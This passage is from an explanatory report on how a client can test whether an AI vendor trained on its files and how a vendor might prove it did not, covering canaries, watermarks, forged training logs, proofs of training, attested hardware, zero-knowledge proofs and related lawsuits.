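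All of these obstacles make it harder to catch a vendor that trained on the files, but none makes a false accusation more likely. A canary that ranks 400th is therefore not evidence that the vendor kept its promise.

### Watermarks

A data watermark spreads the signal through the text, which makes it harder to remove than a single string. In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) replace the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms, so "quick", "jumps" and "lazy" become "speedy", "leaps" and "sluggish". They trained seven open models on watermarked text and found that the watermark made membership inference more accurate. With it, they needed about six records to detect, at a p-value below 0.05, that a dataset had been used in training, compared with about 40 without it.

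Substituting synonyms in a doctor's report is risky because a small change in wording can alter the diagnosis. LexiMark also selects words by how unpredictable they are rather than at random, so its p-values still depend on a fair choice of comparison text. The insurer could avoid this dependence by preparing many equally good versions of a letter, sending one at random, and ranking it against the others as it would rank a canary.

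Another approach is to plant invented facts. German and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers added fictitious people or things to the training data and later asked the model about them. An insurer could send a few claims from people who don't exist, each with a randomly chosen detail, such as the make of a damaged boat. These details might survive paraphrasing, and the insurer could test for them from the model's answers alone. This seems to suit claim files better than substituting synonyms, because it leaves real claimants' records unchanged.

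Some of the most encouraging figures come from simulations. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 for five kinds of canary, including rare words, odd phrases and code comments, and 0.864 after complete paraphrasing. Weinberg trained no models. Instead, software drew scores from bell curves, using an assumed gap between trained and untrained models and an assumed share of canaries surviving each defence. The paraphrasing result therefore mainly reflects those assumptions and is not evidence that a real canary would survive.

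### Testing a whole collection

The insurer may care less about one file than about whether the vendor trained on its files at all. Tests of this broader question are called dataset inference, and they are much more powerful because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues estimate the number of matched pairs required for an 80% chance of detection, at a false-positive rate of 5%, as roughly:

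*n* = ((1.64 + 0.84) / *d*)²

Here *d* is the average difference between inserted and held-back documents, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. With the best comparison model, *d* was 0.71 and the test required 13 pairs. It required 14 with a model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public version from before the last stage of training. These counts assume a 5% false-positive rate, which is high for an accusation of breach of contract. For a rate of 0.1%, the first number in the formula becomes 3.09, and the test would require about 31 pairs with the best comparison model.

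These numbers apply only if the files the insurer held back are comparable with the ones it sent. A larger collection won't correct a systematic difference between them. Maini and colleagues, who adapted dataset inference to language models, suggested using authors' unpublished drafts for comparison, a proposal that Zhang and colleagues reject.

The insurer could get a better comparison by pairing similar claims and tossing a coin to decide which one goes to the vendor and which one its own adjusters answer. If the vendor trained on none of these files, the file it received should have the lower loss in about half of the pairs. With 20 pairs, the chance that it would have the lower loss in 17 or more is about 0.13%. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test favoured the inserted document in 85% of pairs, or 17 out of 20, but only with the best comparison model. The insurer would probably need many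 more pairs, and would have to do without the vendor's help on the claims it held back.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the owner must do first | What limits false accusations | Where the results come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on an existing file | Nothing | Nothing reliable if the training data is secret | Trained models |
| Random canary and rank test | Plant one of many equally likely strings | The random draw | A mathematical proof for false accusations |
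| Synonym watermark (German and colleagues) | Reword the files | A fair choice of comparison text | Seven trained models |
| Five kinds of canary (Weinberg) | Add unusual words, phrases or claims | A comparison with control phrases | Simulation only |
| Pairs chosen by coin toss (Banaei and colleagues) | Hold back one file from each pair | The coin tosses | One model with one billion weights |

### Training on a model's outputs

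Model vendors face the reverse problem when they forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A vendor can watermark its outputs by using a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then making the model slightly more likely to use green ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green words where a human writer would have used about nine, which would happen by chance about seven times in 100 trillion. A model trained on watermarked text also becomes somewhat more likely to use green words, so the vendor can check a competitor's output for an excess of them. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, this can work even if only 5% of the competitor's training text was watermarked. The vendor has to start watermarking before anyone copies its outputs, and a competitor may weaken the signal by paraphrasing them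 before training.

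## Can a provider prove that data was not used?

A vendor can give good evidence that one training run did not use a claim file, but no current method proves that it never trained on the file. The insurer can show that the file was used by finding a single trace in one model, such as a canary. To prove the file was never used, the vendor has to account for every run it carried out, including abandoned experiments, and for every copy of the file, including backups, notes and summaries. Even an honest vendor therefore can't prove this just by letting others inspect the model it sells.

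### Searching the data and testing the model

The most direct evidence is a search of the training data. Banaei and colleagues needed documents that OLMo 2 had not been trained on, so they searched all 8.3 tebibytes of its public training data for word-for-word overlaps of at least 40 words with their candidate documents. They replaced the 156 documents that overlapped, but shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. For the same reason, a search like this would miss an agent's note that a claimant has multiple sclerosis. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls training-set membership inherently fuzzy and recommends definitions that also cover where data came from and how developers processed it. The insurer's contract should therefore specify whether training on a summary counts as training on the file.

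If the vendor won't disclose its training data, a statistical test may help. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models rank the tokens of a dataset by probability. The rankings agree more closely when neither model has trained on the dataset than when one of them has. The test correctly identified every unused dataset it was tried on. However, it applies only to whole datasets and needs access to the model's probabilities.

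### The forging result

A vendor might instead hand over the model's weights and a log of the training run. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed why this may not prove that a file wasn't used. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. If a claim file has a gradient of 2 and the other file in its batch has a gradient of 4, the average is 3. Two unrelated files with gradients of 1 and 5 also average 3, so they would change the weights in the same way. Real gradients are long lists of numbers, so exact matches are unlikely, but a verifier has to tolerate small differences because computers round numbers differently.

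A dishonest vendor could exploit that tolerance after training on the file. For each step that used the file, it would look for a substitute batch *B* without the file that moves the weights from *wₜ* to almost the same *wₜ₊₁*:

distance between *wₜ₊₁* and Update(*wₜ*, *B*) ≤ ε

The vendor would then write the substitute batches into the log. The model would stay the same, but the log would describe a plausible run that never used the file. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and prove that some datasets allow it for any ε above zero, where ε is the largest error the verifier accepts. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a series of saved weights can prove that a record was absent. Forging would also let a vendor claim to have retrained a model without a deleted file when it had done nothing.

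Their experiment was small. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits, tried many random batches that left out a chosen image, and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. Forging a log also doesn't undermine the evidence from a canary that ranks first in its list, because that evidence doesn't depend on the vendor's log.

Later work suggests that forging is difficult in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks do not match the original gradients closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect them. Many matching batches may exist in theory, but the forger needs one made of valid data, which for a language model means text. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds showing that data capable of forging a given update is rare, although it leaves open the question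 of forging over many steps. A forger must also be able to choose batches after training, and a developer can give up that ability by fixing the order of the data before training starts.

### Records and certificates

The easiest evidence to produce is the vendor's own records. Lineage records show which files went into each dataset, which jobs read it and which models those jobs produced. Access logs show who opened each file and when. Together they would let the insurer follow claim 4417 from arrival to deletion and check that no training job is recorded as having read it. A system like Meta's Policy Zones already has to determine most of this information to enforce its labels.

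The insurer would see only what the vendor chose to record. The vendor could send the insurer a hash of each day's log, so that the insurer could detect any later change to an entry. But if an engineer copied the files to a laptop and trained on them there, the log would not show the training, and the hash would still match.

Audit certificates rely on outside auditors, who examine a vendor's controls rather than its datasets. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality, and for a "Type 2" report it also tests whether they worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI that covers policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An auditor might confirm that the vendor requires approval before a job uses client data and check a sample of approvals, but would not normally search the training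 sets for the insurer's files. These certificates are therefore reasonable evidence that a vendor is careful, but weak evidence that it isn't hiding something.

### Re-running parts of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure called proof of training data, which lets a verifier check the training run itself.

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a random number *r* to make a seed: seed = H(H(*d₁*), H(*d₂*), …, H(*dₙ*), *r*).
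2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one file would produce a completely different order, which blocks forging.
3. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
4. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, and tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data that supposedly came just before it. Models briefly overfit to what they have just seen.
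5. The verifier re-runs any suspicious segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The main weakness is in detecting undeclared extra data. The overfitting test can't find it, because the verifier doesn't know which extra files to test. Choi and colleagues could detect additions by re-running the affected segment, and even a 5% addition of a different kind of text caused a visible jump in the weights. But 5% of a segment in their experiment was about 25 million tokens, or roughly 4,600 claim files of 4,000 words each. They acknowledge that the method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, and so can't yet detect copyright violations.

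Unlike a regulator, the insurer knows exactly which files to look for. A verifier could run the overfitting test on those claim files at every checkpoint, to look for any trace before it fades. Choi and colleagues did not try this, and the errors described in the previous section would still apply.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step instead of saving occasional checkpoints. Their software adds a fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the data to a signed chain, then replays a random selection of steps to check that the record is true. The resulting certificate can answer whether a particular text was in the run. If the software replays a share *q* of the steps and the trainer falsified *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

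1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of steps. At that rate, the chance of detection is 95% if the trainer falsified 300 steps but less than 10% if it falsified ten. A vendor could fit a small set of claim files into ten steps, so the insurer would want a higher rate. The verifier also needs access to the training data to guard against a trainer who falsely says it left a file out. In the fast version of the system, the signing software runs on the trainer's own computers, and the guarantee holds only if the trainer can't copy or alter that software.

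### Checking in attested hardware

Attested hardware could do the checking without showing anyone the data or weights, but running all of training inside a sealed area is usually impractical. In tests by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026), training a modest image model this way took 31 times as long, and large language models didn't fit in the protected memory.

The AFTUNE system trains on ordinary processors and checks parts of the work later. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. During training, the provider sends the client hashes of the values at the edges of each block. The client then picks blocks at random, and an attested program recomputes them and reports whether the results match the hashes. The provider has to commit to its results before it knows which blocks the client will pick. It also has to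 store between 179 and 304 gigabytes of data for every 2,048 examples with the largest model.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides the work similarly for differentially private training. The sealed area generates the noise and checks the calculations done by an untrusted graphics processor. If the insurer allowed training up to a maximum ε, this setup could show that the vendor had stayed within that limit.

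AFTUNE's client supplies the training data and wants proof that the provider used it, whereas the insurer wants proof that the vendor did not use its claim files. To prove this, the vendor would have to commit to its full dataset and let an attested program search it for those files. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running such audits in trusted hardware without exposing sensitive data or the model, but notes that they still require trust in the hardware's makers.

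### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave the stated result. It reveals nothing else about the secret inputs and doesn't require trust in a chip maker. Garg, Goel and colleagues defined a version for training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. A developer commits to a dataset and proves that a declared method turned it into a particular model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which adds a second stage where auditors can ask questions about the committed data and weights. The insurer might ask whether the dataset contains any 40-word passage from its files, and learn only the answer.

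The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a system called VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one step of adapter training on models with three billion to 13 billion weights. At the slowest rate, 1,000 steps would take almost three days. A vendor could accept that delay for one important adapter, but not for a large model's original training.

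Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could reduce the overhead on large training runs to 2–10%. The developer would commit to the data in advance and record hashes during training, while an auditor's devices copied the traffic between machines. The auditor would then demand proofs for randomly chosen training steps. Nobody has built this system, and the researchers estimate that a deployable prototype would take about three years.

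In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The proof doesn't cover training, so it can't establish what data the model was trained on, but it could solve a problem with canaries by giving the insurer trustworthy scores for its 1,000 references without revealing the weights. Proving the scores one at a time would take about 36 hours.

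The table compares the methods that check a training run with ordinary records and audits.

| Evidence | What the verifier sees | Largest model shown | Added cost | Main gap within a declared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage records and logs | Whatever the vendor recorded | Any size | Low | Missing entries |
| SOC 2 or ISO 42001 | Controls and samples of paperwork | Any size | Audit fees | No search of the data |
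| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | Data, code and checkpoints | 124 million weights, with some tests at 1 billion | 1.3% of training compute, before any re-runs | Small additions |
| Signed record of every step (Liu and Sharma) | A certificate, plus the data to confirm exclusion | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Few falsified steps, or tampering with the signer |
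| Spot checks in attested hardware (Jin and colleagues) | Hashes and the results of checks | 14 billion weights | 11–28% more time | Blocks nobody checked, or broken hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training (Xia and colleagues) | A proof | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the normal time per step | Paraphrases in the committed data |

### Undeclared runs and laundered data

Every method in the table can be sound and still miss a second training run that the vendor never declared. Such a run is easy to hide because it can be short. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a model with 14 billion weights took less than two minutes to train on 2,048 examples. The vendor could produce a valid certificate for the model it shows the insurer and use a different model for its other clients. To rule this out, the vendor would need to prove that each reply came from the certified model and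 account for all its computers.

Researchers in AI governance are working on the second problem. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes devices that record a data centre's network traffic in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Inspectors could then check samples of the traffic to distinguish training from ordinary use. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that the largest training runs necessarily lack a property that ordinary use naturally has, and proposes ways to check for it. Both proposals are aimed at very large training runs. A short fine-tuning job on a single machine would probably be much harder to detect, and the vendor could run it in a data centre that nobody monitors.

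The vendor could also disguise its use of the claim files by training one model on them and then training its product on fictional letters written by that model. The product's certificate would truthfully list only the letters, even though they could pass on some of the first model's tendencies. The insurer could require a certificate for every model that produced training data, back to models that existed before it sent any files. But this requirement would cover only text that the vendor admits a model wrote.

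### What happens in court

Courts currently rely on inspection. In the New York Times and Daily News copyright case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (simulated computers) so the newspapers could search its training datasets for their articles. Lawyers and experts had spent over 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased data on 14 November 2024, according to *OpenAI Accidentally Deletes Data in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit*. Yadav (2024) reports in *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* that the loss affected one of the two machines and forced the newspapers to redo weeks of work.

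The dispute then widened to what OpenAI's models had produced. In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had misrepresented for two years how well it could search its training data and logs for their content, according to The New York Times (2026), which is a party to the case. The motion also asks the court to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of output logs. These allegations are unproven. The publishers' evidence has had problems too. They withdrew a key study after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

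One advantage of inspection over the technical proofs is that a court can demand every relevant dataset and punish a company that hides one. But the searchers still depend on the company to identify the datasets and keep the machines working. Inspection is also expensive. At $300 an hour, 150 hours of searching would cost $45,000, more than the $40,000 in damages the vendor in the earlier example could recover from Anthropic.

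In January 2025, a paying LinkedIn customer filed a proposed class action accusing the company of breaking its contract by disclosing private messages to others for AI training. LinkedIn denied the claim, and the customer dropped the case nine days later. The customer's lawyer said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it had not used private messages for training. The evidence never became public, so other customers could not judge it.
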